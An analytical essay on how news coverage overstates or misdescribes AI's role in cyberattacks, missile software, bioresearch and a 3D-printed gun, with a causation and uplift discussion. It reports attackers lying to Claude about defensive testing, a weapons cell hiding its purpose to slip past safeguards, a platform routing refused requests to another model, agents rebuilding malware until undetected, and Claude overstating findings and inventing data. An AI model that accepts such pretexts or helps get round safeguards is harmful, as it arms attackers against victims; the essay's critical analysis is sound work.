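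CyberScoop, whose interview did the most to correct the record, reported that the attack used several models, apparently because the agent had collected keys for services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. According to Silicon Canals, Clark told TechCrunch that those keys were loot. The keys don't show which model ran the attack, and Sysdig never found out.

Walton also claimed that the operator looked like an amateur. The attack code had displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the files even by paying. He said that the operator had also failed to provide a Bitcoin address, but Sysdig could not establish this. On 20 July, Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that JadePuffer had returned to the same Langflow machine with a purpose-built program for encrypting the files of AI models. The new program used a standard design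 that lets whoever holds the right private key unlock the files. When an attempt to download it failed, the agent built and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes to get around the problem.

Sysdig linked the two attacks because both ransom notes gave the same contact address. The second attack is better evidence of a human behind JadePuffer than anything in the first report, since somebody seems to have improved the tools between the attacks. It also makes the label "amateur" seem premature.

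By the end of August, the wording had become more measured. Campus Technology's headline, *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), is about as accurate as a headline on this subject can be. The article includes the security firm NCC Group's assessment that humans chose the target and set up the infrastructure.

### Eighty to ninety per cent of what?

The earlier case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

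The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in a note on the case that the attackers had told Claude it was working for a security company on defensive tests. Claude could not have chosen espionage as the goal, because the attackers had lied to it about their purpose.

Coverage focused mainly on Anthropic's finding that AI had executed "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently", which Help Net Security quotes in *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*. Anthropic also found that people had "strategic supervisory roles" and intervened at strategic junctures. The word "tactical" restricts the percentage to execution.

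People often dropped the restriction when they repeated the number. Fortune (2025) described it as a share of "the work", and Paul, Weiss wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 per cent "of the operation". Anthropic dropped it too, in a blog post quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, which said AI performed "80-90% of the campaign". A campaign includes deciding whom to spy on and why, so Anthropic claimed more in the blog post than in the report it was announcing.

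An AI's share of an attack can vary greatly depending on whether we count steps or decisions. Suppose a gang robs an online shop in 100 steps. An AI agent performs 90 of them, such as trying logins, reading files and copying records. People perform the other ten, which include all five important decisions: which shop to attack, when to stop looking around and break in, whether to use a stolen password, which data to take, and whether to sell it or demand a ransom.

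AI did 90 per cent of the work if we count steps, but none of it if we count important decisions. If each of the agent's steps takes 20 seconds and each of the people's takes 27 minutes, the agent works for half an hour and the people for four and a half hours, so AI does 10 per cent of the work by time. Counting attempts gives a less capable agent a larger share. If the agent needs ten attempts at each step, it makes 900 of the 910 attempts, or nearly 99 per cent.

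All four figures are correct, and a writer could choose whichever suits the story. The count of decisions is no more neutral than the others, because somebody had to judge that the agent's own decisions, such as which file to open next, did not matter. And without the agent's work, the gang's five decisions would not have led to the theft of any records.

Anthropic based its estimate that AI did "80 to 90 per cent" of the "tactical work" on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". At the peak of the attack, according to the company, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. A measure that relies on the number of requests will give a larger share to whichever participant makes them fastest. The estimate could still be right, but "80 to 90 per cent" sounds like a measurement, and "tactical work" doesn't specify what was counted.

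Dividing the work between humans and AI also leaves out the other software involved. Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "an execution engine within a larger automated system". Claude performed specific technical actions on the human operators' instructions, while other software tracked the attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Some of the model's apparent independence was therefore ordinary automation that a person had designed beforehand.

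### The critics of 2025

Many security researchers disliked Anthropic's report. The consultant Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. In the same article Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT Sloan paper on ransomware, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Another consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack, a technology news site. When a US senator expressed alarm about the case, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that hope to write the rules for their own industry.

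The complaint about unpublished indicators was fair, because without them other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. But publishing them would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because only Anthropic had Claude's conversations with the attackers.

Critics also pointed out that few of the attacks had succeeded and that the attackers had used common open-source tools. The low success rate is a good reason to doubt that the campaign did great damage, but it has little bearing on who carried out the steps, since an agent can work alone and fail. The common tools are a reason for calm, because defenders know how to detect them. But an attack can be autonomous without being new, and Sysdig openly acknowledged that JadePuffer's techniques were old.

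Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, had a different objection. He refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", as quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He asked why a model would do what spies wanted nine times out of ten when honest researchers ran into refusals and errors. Part of the answer is that the spies ran into errors too. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, and the company thought this still made fully autonomous attacks unlikely.

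Tentler was right to doubt that the spies behind the 2025 campaign had a special ability. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the campaign's operating model had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

That report describes a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic labels GTG-20006. The company says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers working for Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

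Spies of this kind used to write their own malicious software and use it until security companies learned to recognise it. Then they had to spend time and money writing more. GTG-20006 used AI agents to automate this cycle. The agents watched for signs that security products had detected one of the group's programs, then changed, rebuilt and retested it until nothing detected it. Other automated workflows registered website addresses, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims who had fallen for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows' written instructions.

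The results went well beyond those of 2025. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations and a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority. AI extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

In 2025, several researchers said that AI agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. GTG-20006's agents have since done so routinely, JadePuffer's did so within a single attack, and by November 2026 Google had found a system that ran every stage of an intrusion. The Chinese campaign's low success rate also no longer indicates what such attacks can achieve.

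Other objections have held up better. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check its figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and later attacks cannot confirm a figure about an earlier one. The account of GTG-20006 also comes from Anthropic, whose model the spies used, but it has some outside support. Microsoft had published a report in July on one of the group's methods, which used hotel guest wifi, and Anthropic this time included indicators of compromise.

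The distinction between direction and execution also holds in the Russian case. The targets, which ranged from Ukrainian officials to drone manufacturers, reflect the interests of a government at war. Anthropic describes the AI as breaking into systems "under the actor's direction", and nothing in its account suggests that the agents chose whom to spy on.

### Telling a person from a machine by the clock

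Anthropic could read the attackers' conversations with Claude, but the security company Bitdefender had no such access when it investigated a break-in at a British school by an affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware group. The attacker then reached other schools by linking their separate networks, mostly with tools that come with Windows.

*3AM Hits European Schools*, published in November 2026, calls the attack a hybrid in which a person did some of the work at a keyboard and an AI model did the rest. Marius Baciu, the company researcher who wrote it, sorts attacks into three categories, much as Sophos does. Parts of this attack looked like the category in which AI operates the intrusion itself.

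The argument rests mainly on timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed and ran it again, unchanged, 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change after another 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite for a different Windows tool 47 seconds after that. A person needs longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it, but across nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command had changed.

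Moving on to a new task took minutes. Before that series of retries, the commands were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the results and deciding what to do next. From this timing, Baciu concludes that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

The commands had other signs that a model wrote them. One used the wrong port and login method to try to reach the school's backup software, the kind of mistake that comes from writing from memory instead of checking the manual. The attacker's scripts also had numbered revisions and labelled their own output.

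The timing in the school attack is decent evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that no person relayed them to the school's computers. Baciu says Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine. It could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying error messages into a chatbot and pasting the answers back. This is a serious possibility, because 40 seconds is enough time to copy and paste. JadePuffer's agent, by contrast, reacted within 12 seconds of its failed login and sent a 15-line fix 19 seconds later.

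Human involvement is also an inference. A ten-minute pause might mean that a person was thinking, but an agent could have been waiting for a slow process or its next scheduled run. Nine retries are a small sample, and a patient attacker could have prepared several versions of a command in advance. The article's subtitle, "Part Human, Part Agentic Loop", is more certain than the evidence allows, though the text beneath it is suitably cautious. A fair description would be "probably a person with a model".

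Investigators sometimes have direct evidence of who directed an attack and don't have to infer it from the length of pauses. The security firm CloudSEK found an entire working folder that an attacker had accidentally exposed to the internet. It contained transcripts of the attacker's sessions with several AI coding agents, including the instructions a person had typed. The operator had switched off all the agents' requests for approval and was assigning them tasks through the messaging app Telegram.

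### Does human direction mean that AI's role was overstated?

The *Insurance Journal* writer said that no human had directed JadePuffer, but one had. Human direction does not by itself show that reports of what the AI did were exaggerated, though people who have seen a few of these stories disproved may assume it does.

The discovery that somebody chose the victim does not change what the AI agent did. The statement "An AI agent carried out the technical steps" was true of JadePuffer before Clark's clarification and remained true afterwards.

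AI can contribute a lot to an attack even when humans direct it. The Russian operators chose every target that mattered to them, but Anthropic thinks the agents' constant rebuilding of their software has shifted the burden from attackers to defenders. Knowing who gave the orders does not settle whether AI makes that much difference, which is a question about uplift.

The rule also treats direction as either present or absent, although one decision can cover a single victim or thousands. JadePuffer's operator picked a particular server. The attacker whose folder CloudSEK found was running two campaigns, one aimed at chosen cryptocurrency organisations and the other at vulnerable systems anywhere on the internet. The files held records of over 12,000 WordPress websites on which the attacker had created a secret administrator account. A person set the second campaign's goal but surely did not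 consider those websites one at a time. A human did direct the attack, but knowing that would not help the owner of any one site much in understanding why theirs was chosen.

Sometimes no human directs the attack, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Readers who assume a human hacker is behind every such story would have been wrong in this case.

Even when a person chooses the goal and the victim, the agent's decisions can determine how much harm follows. JadePuffer's operator presumably wanted a ransom and so needed to be able to give the files back, but the agent's code discarded the only key. Sysdig could not see the instructions, so the operator may have asked for this. If not, the victim lost those files permanently because of the agent's mistake.

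## Writing software for a weapon and building one

JadePuffer's agent wrote working code and ran it, and the victim lost its databases. Code that steers a rocket does nothing until somebody has also built an engine and a body and assembled a rocket that flies. A reporter who correctly says that AI wrote a weapon's software can therefore still be wrong to say that anybody has the weapon.

Suppose a forger asks a chatbot for a program that lines up the front and back of a banknote. His first message is already an *attempt*. When the program works, he has a *component*. He achieves the *outcome* only when a shopkeeper accepts one of his notes. An editor who runs the headline "Forger uses AI to fool shops" after the first message has skipped two stages, even if everything in the article about the chatbot is true.

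### The rocket cell in Yemen

The case of the Yemeni weapons cell, which Anthropic labels GTG-87001, involved three programmes. The first was a guided rocket, and the second was a multi-stage ballistic missile for which the cell stated a range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a set of missile designs called R2000. One variant included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

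People in the cell decided what to build, supplied the hardware and fired the rocket. Claude wrote and tuned the code that steers and stabilises a flying vehicle, and the cell also used Claude to simulate a flight. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic compares this to a team leader delegating to a small group of engineers. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through, partly because the cell hid what the software was for.

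In the terms used earlier, Claude made a component, and people supplied all the direction.

Anthropic has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. It knows that the cell test-fired a guided rocket, and concludes that the test probably failed, because within hours somebody asked Claude why it had failed. That question is good evidence of a failure. The lack of evidence for a working weapon is less informative, because Anthropic could read the cell's conversations with Claude but could not see its workshops. It describes its view of the whole programme as limited.

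### Six headlines about the same case

The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Yemen Fighters Used Claude AI To Build Guided Rockets, Missiles* (2026) are the same article by the news agency AFP, which both papers published on 11 September. Their editors chose different verbs for the headline, "seek" in the first and "build" in the second.

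Other outlets wrote their own stories. Gulf News published Abraham's *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software*, and The National, another newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, published Harisi's (2026) *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons*. Free Press Journal's *Yemen Weapons Cell Tied To Houthis Used Claude AI For Missile Guidance Software* is worded much like Abraham's headline but adds the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Tom's Hardware used the strongest wording in *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships*, which continues "and build hypersonic missiles".

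| Headline | Actor | Verb | Object | Compared with Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham | Yemen weapons cell | develop | missile software | Accurate |
| Free Press Journal | Yemen weapons cell "tied to Houthis" | used for | missile guidance software | Accurate about the software, but Anthropic does not name the Houthis |
| The Express Tribune | Yemen fighters | seek | guided weapons | Accurate but vague |
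| Deccan Chronicle | Yemen fighters | build | guided rockets, missiles | The cell fired one rocket, and the test appears to have failed |
| Harisi | Yemeni rebels | design and build | guided weapons | Right about design, too strong about building |
| Tom's Hardware | Iran and Houthi rebels | build | hypersonic missiles | No evidence that anybody built one |

The word "build" in these headlines overstates the outcome. The headlines don't exaggerate how much Claude acted alone, since every one has people as its subject and nobody wrote that Claude had built a missile.

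"Used AI to build" can describe a purpose or a result, but most readers will assume a result, just as they assume that someone who "used a loan to buy a house" now owns the house. "Seek" leaves the outcome open. "Develop" is accurate in Abraham's headline because its object is software, which the cell did develop.

The word "build" is partly accurate for the rocket, since the cell had one to fire. Nothing supports the word for the hypersonic missile, which appears in Anthropic's account only as one variant in a set of designs. The National itself describes "proposed missile variants" in the summary line under its headline.

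The group certainly used Claude, but it is uncertain whether the group built weapons that work. AFP's first sentence slightly misplaces that doubt by saying the group "attempted to use" Claude to build rockets and missiles.

The second ambiguous verb in the Tom's Hardware headline is "target", which can mean to select a ship or to fire at it. "Target US warships" refers to a separate case, in which an Iran-linked user had Claude compile public information about American naval forces and recommend targets. Anthropic described only the selection of targets. The end of the headline, about the Houthis using "the bot to code ballistic missile guidance systems", is fairly accurate apart from the name.

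Reports named the Houthis with more certainty as the story spread. AFP wrote that the case was "likely to involve the Houthis". Volz wrote in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context made the reference to them clear. The technology columnist Elgan (2026) wrote "Houthis, obviously" in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*. None of them offered evidence beyond the location.

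The reporters are probably right, because it is hard to see how anybody could run three missile programmes in northern Yemen and fire a rocket there without the Houthis' consent. But this is their inference, and Free Press Journal attributed it to Anthropic by ending its headline with "Anthropic Report Suggests". The Associated Press kept to what is known by writing "Users in Houthi-held Yemen". The journalist Shalev (2026) points out that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi", although his own article is titled *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*.

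### How worrying was it?

Akash Shah argues for alarm in *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), written for GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. Armed groups without state backing have often wanted advanced weapons but lacked the trained engineers to develop them. Here Claude did the engineers' work, and Shah believes this is the first publicly documented case, on this scale, of such a group replacing an engineering team with a commercial coding agent.

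The failed test may make the case more worrying. Rocket builders learn from failures, and a team without the right specialist could spend weeks looking for the fault. This cell was using Claude to look for it within hours, although Anthropic does not say whether the cell found the cause. Banning the cell's accounts did not undo the work, because it had already built simulation tools that run offline and without Claude.

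The models are also improving. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that a year earlier they would have been worse at optimising a drone or a missile's software. Anthropic's tests show steady progress on simulated weapons tasks. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote of the Yemen case, "Expect more of this", arguing that AI spreads expertise to everyone, including people who will misuse it.

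Shah's evidence for a wider pattern is weaker. He points to a second group in the same report, Russian freelancers who used Claude to work on a swarm of attack drones, and argues that two unrelated groups have now used AI to make up for a shortage of specialists. But Anthropic describes the Russians as a small, specialised team with ties to a university, and they used most of their accounts for ordinary freelance work. They seem to have been specialists already, so Claude may have saved them time rather than supplied expertise they lacked. GNET also refers to the Yemeni cell's use of AI "to improve the precision and range" of ballistic missiles. Like "build", this phrase can suggest a finished result. Improvement was the cell's aim, but nobody has shown that any missile became more precise or flew further.

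Guidance software is only one part of a missile. The cell also needed engines, fuel, sensors and materials that could survive the flight, none of which a chatbot can supply. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, notes that the Houthis claim to manufacture weapons at home but need imported components at every level of assembly. Those components had become harder to get by March 2026, when the Iranian port at the start of the smuggling route was under bombardment and Yemeni government forces had intercepted three vessels in less than 20 days.

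Anthropic writes that the developers in its weapons cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, which limits how much of the programme can be credited to Claude. But if a group already has nearly everything else it needs, the part Claude supplies may matter most.

No missile specialist seems to have published an assessment of the case. The most specific technical objection came from Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, who called this kind of phone-based guidance a second-year undergraduate group project and said university rocket clubs do similar things with cheap computers. He is not a missile engineer, but he could well be right about a small rocket. Student clubs are no guide to a missile meant to fly 2,000 kilometres, though. Even easy work needs someone who can do it, and Shah worries about a shortage of such people.

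Both sides can be right because they are talking about different stages. The cell obtained engineering work that it would otherwise have needed people to do, so those who worry about expertise spreading have a real example. Nobody has shown that the cell obtained a weapon, and how much closer Claude brought it to one is a question of uplift.

### When the software is the finished product

In some projects, a software component leads much more directly to an outcome. Anthropic also found a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. Anthropic says the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant check from the part that writes dossiers on individual phone numbers.

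"Consultant used AI to build mass surveillance system" would be an accurate headline, because the product was software and writing it was most of building it. The intelligence service runs the platform on its own machines with a different AI model, and Anthropic admits that banning the consultant's account had no effect on the platform. In the coverage described above, this case got far less attention than the Yemeni missiles, even though it was the only one of the two with a working result.

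The other conventional weapons cases fall in between. A user in China worked through 12 versions of a program for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences, and at one point set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A planner could use such a program as soon as it works, but carrying out the plan would still require aircraft and jamming equipment. Another user in China had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. A proposal comes before a component, since it is meant to persuade somebody to pay for one.

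The Russian freelancers got further with their drones. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. They designed it so that an onboard model could select targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. Anthropic wrote that they "set out to build" the swarm. Elgan wrote that they used Claude Code to build it, and that the swarm "could select people to kill". The freelancers' intentions were as bad as he makes them sound, but his account would lead a reader to picture drones in the air, when Anthropic described tests at a workbench.

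### What the scientists wanted

There is no serious doubt about what the Yemeni cell wanted, but it is unclear what it got. In the five biology cases in the same report, it is unclear what the scientists wanted but fairly clear what Claude provided, which ranged from editing and data analysis to a complete grant application.

In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. This research was *dual-use*, meaning that the same work could serve medicine or weapons. Knowing about such changes could help vaccine developers, but the experiments could also produce a more harmful virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work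 at a military institute.

Klein told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". He added that it was concerning for a military institution to do this kind of work. Both statements seem right, and a newspaper needs to print them together.

Some other cases look more innocent. Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but the plan was to remove a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus. Another scientist used Claude to compile an atlas of animal venoms to find painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic was concerned that the same knowledge would also help somebody who wanted a stronger virus or a paralysing drug.

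The scientists' secrecy does not show that their work was harmful, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries. They disguised where they were, and some hid by using services that resell access to Claude, but a scientist there who wanted help with a harmless study of wheat would have had to do the same. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned the accounts in the two cases on venoms and toxins for breaking its rules on location.

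Other signs are harder to explain away, such as the military institute and the instruction to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

Anthropic argues that only amateurs are openly malicious and that skilled weapons developers would make their requests look like medical work, so a scientist's respectable explanation doesn't rule out a weapons programme. That is correct, but such an explanation doesn't show that a programme exists either. If honest and dishonest scientists would send Claude the same messages, we can't tell from the messages which kind sent them.

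An individual's intentions may be the wrong thing to look for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A reporter who interviewed one of them could have written, in good faith, that the work was harmless.

Some headlines ignored all this. The opening sentence of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes scientific researchers using Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons". Elgan's headline is stronger still, because "already creating bioweapons" asserts both an intention and a result, but his article mentions only attempts and "potential bioweapons". Anthropic judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help, and thought the researcher's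 plan was in its very early phases. It offered no evidence in any of the five cases that anyone had made a weapon.

The headline on Volz's article is much better, with the phrase "possible efforts". The article begins with "several potential plots", which is not as good because "plot" implies bad intentions.

Experts were sometimes less cautious than the company. Anthropic showed the report before publication to Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Klein had said that nobody knew whether the chikungunya research was for weapons, and Weber did not explain what evidence he had that it was.

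Weber's background makes his reading worth taking seriously. He also told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. If the scientists worked in one of those countries, a weapons programme is a more likely explanation than it would be in a country like Portugal. But Anthropic did not name the countries, so readers cannot tell whether this applies. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also saw the report early, likewise assumed the intention when she referred to "bad actors" trying to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens.

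Anthropic deserves some of the blame for the headlines. It put the scientists in a chapter on "biological misuse", in a report otherwise about spies, fraudsters and missile builders. Its disclaimer about intent comes several paragraphs in, and its clearest statement of what the cases mean comes at the end, where it writes that they are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The studies of health news suggest that reporters would have been more careful if the summary they read first had been worded more carefully.

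The research matters even if the intent behind it is in doubt. A well-meaning scientist can create a dangerous virus and lose control of it, and Anthropic mentions laboratory accidents among the risks of the bird flu work. The group behind that work probably had physical samples of the virus. A company can also reasonably refuse a customer on suspicion alone, because a wrongly banned scientist loses a research tool, while a missed weapons programme could kill a great many people. But newspapers need stronger evidence before they call someone a maker of biological weapons.

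### A gun "made" by AI

In October 2026 the American gun-rights activist Cody Wilson presented what he called "the first AI-made gun". According to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026), the pistol misfired once and then fired twice while a journalist from The Verge watched. Wilson openly wanted a gun and got one that fires, but it is doubtful that AI "made" it.

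Wilson is the founder of Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit that became known for publishing plans for 3D-printed guns. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*, which draws on The Verge's reporting, explains that the new pistol, the WASP, was designed with a custom model that Wilson commissioned and named GatGPT. The model learned from DEFCAD, a large online library of gun designs that people had built up over years.

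Wilson decided to make a gun, but it is harder to say who chose the design. The gun closely resembles the Liberator, the single-shot plastic pistol he made more than a decade ago. The model may have reproduced a design from its training files, or Wilson may have steered it towards something he knew would work. Telling which happened would require knowing how many designs GatGPT proposed, which ones he rejected and what he changed. Life.ru describes a pistol "created by a neural network" in its headline, but says in its summary that AI helped with the design.

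Somebody printed the parts, assembled them, loaded the gun and fired it. "AI-designed" would be a defensible description if the model did most of the design, but "AI-made" also credits the software with the physical work of building the gun.

Most of the coverage mentioned Wilson's role. In the summary line of *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds Like* (Landymore, 2026), the activist created a generator "to design and 3D-print a working handgun". This is nearly accurate, although a model can only produce the file that a printer uses. *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026) put Wilson's boast in quotation marks and hinted at a motive by noting that fashionable technologies attract "grifters and mountebanks". Like the companies accused of criti-hype, Wilson can gain when people find his invention frightening.

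The WASP adds little to what he could already do, because he had made a similar pistol without AI. His larger claim is to have built "an AI that can generate guns". If that is true, the main concern is people who could not have designed a gun themselves. His demonstration doesn't show whether GatGPT would work for them, because he is one of the most experienced makers of printed guns in the world.

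## How much difference AI made to the outcome

It is fairly easy to judge how much AI added to Cody Wilson's pistol, because he had already made a similar one without it. Investigators rarely have such a comparison for an attack. They may know what the attacker did with AI, but they have to estimate what that person would have done without it.

If the attack would have failed without AI, then AI was a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. In the same way, a shop's unlocked door is a but-for cause of a theft if the thief would have gone home on finding it locked. Uplift makes the same comparison with probabilities. For an attacker's chance of success, it is

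uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI),

where P stands for probability and everything except the AI stays the same.

### Two percentage points, or one success in six

Suppose 100 scammers each use AI to write a fake invoice, and 12 of them get the money. Without AI, 10 of them would have got it. The uplift from AI is the difference, two percentage points.

If AI never spoiled a fraud that would otherwise have worked, then ten of the 12 successful frauds would have succeeded without it, and AI accounts for the other two. A newspaper that blamed AI for all 12 because every swindler used it would overstate its effect sixfold.

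The general formula for AI's share of the successes is

share = (P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)) / P(success with AI),

which here is (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.12, or one sixth. The share and the uplift can give very different impressions. If AI had raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent, the uplift would still be two points, but AI would account for about 95 per cent of the successes. Someone who heard only the first figure might think AI hardly mattered, and someone who heard only the second might not realise that nearly every attempt still failed.

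Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the formula gives the probability that a particular success needed AI only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the people with and without AI do not differ in other ways that affect their success. If the best swindlers are the quickest to adopt AI, their skill explains some of the extra payments. The second is that AI never turns a success into a failure. If it sometimes does, as when a chatbot misspells the bakery's name and gives the fraud away, the formula gives only a minimum for that probability. All three rows of this table fit the same totals, 12 successes with AI and 10 without.

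| Frauds that AI rescued | Frauds that AI spoiled | Successes with AI | Share of successes that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 5 in 12 |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | All |

The last row is far-fetched, because every fraud that would have worked without AI would have to fail with it. But the totals alone cannot rule it out.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether a factor more than doubled the risk of a harm, because a factor that did so would account for more than half of the cases. AI multiplied the swindlers' chances by only 1.2, so a bakery that sued an AI company under this rule would lose.

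Uplift can also be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### When something else would have done the job

Suppose a chatbot and an accountant each tell a swindler, on the same afternoon, which invoices small firms pay without checking. Either answer would have been enough. He would still have found out if one of them had not told him, so neither is a but-for cause of what he knows, which seems to imply that he learned it from nobody.

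Philosophers and lawyers call this *overdetermination*. A well-known example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is a house that two fires reach at the same moment, each big enough to destroy it. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, but judges reject that conclusion. They also treat the first fire as the cause when it destroys the house before the second arrives, although neither fire passes the but-for test in that case either.

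Overdetermination is a practical problem with AI because attackers can often choose between several models. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, virologists reached Claude through a platform that evaded the company's regional blocks. The platform's developer set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. If two models would each have given the same help, neither was a but-for cause, even if the virologists could not have managed without AI.

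The phrase "without AI" is therefore vague. It could mean without Claude, without any AI model, or without the internet as well, and how much difference AI made may depend on which is meant. When Anthropic assessed the help Claude gave the bird flu researcher, it said the uplift was substantially lower than its more capable models would have provided. That comparison is between AI models, so it doesn't show how the researcher would have done without one.

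In 1985, the American law professor Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test* to handle overdetermination. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the outcome. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain and defend the test in *Causation*.

To apply the test to the swindler, we list the chatbot's answer, his wish to steal, his email account and a bookkeeper who doesn't check, and leave out the accountant's answer. These conditions are enough for the fraud, but they wouldn't be enough without the chatbot's answer, so that answer is a cause. The accountant's answer is also a cause, because we can make a second list with it in place of the chatbot's. The fire that arrives late is not a cause, because the house has already burned down and no complete set of conditions can include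 that fire.

Wright's simpler rule for information is that it contributed to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in the decision's favour. A chatbot's answer that the swindler read and ignored would not have contributed.

The NESS test is a good guide to what people mean by a *contributing cause*, a factor that helped produce the outcome, whether or not the outcome would have happened without it. But under this test almost any tool the attacker used counts, including the laptop, the mailbox and the chatbot that tidied up the letter. *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) warns that tests of this kind may lead courts to find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

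Wright accepts that very small contributions can be causes, but he would usually excuse the people behind them when the court later decides who is responsible. That works in a courtroom, but a headline doesn't include a separate decision about responsibility. If every attacker now uses AI, as Google's researchers assume, "AI contributed to the attack" will be true of nearly every attack.

Another way to fix the but-for test is to describe the harm more exactly, and ask whether the house would have burned down at that time and in that way. This suits AI, which often makes an attack happen sooner. However, Wright and Puppe point out that with enough detail anything becomes a cause. For example, the victim's hat becomes a cause of an injury if the description of the injury includes the hat.

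According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some courts in effect ask whether the harm would have been just as likely without the act. This question is closer to uplift, and it has the advantage of allowing an answer by degrees.

### A trial with 153 novices

For most attackers, the obvious alternative to AI is the internet. The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is therefore to compare people given AI and the internet with people given only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

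The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

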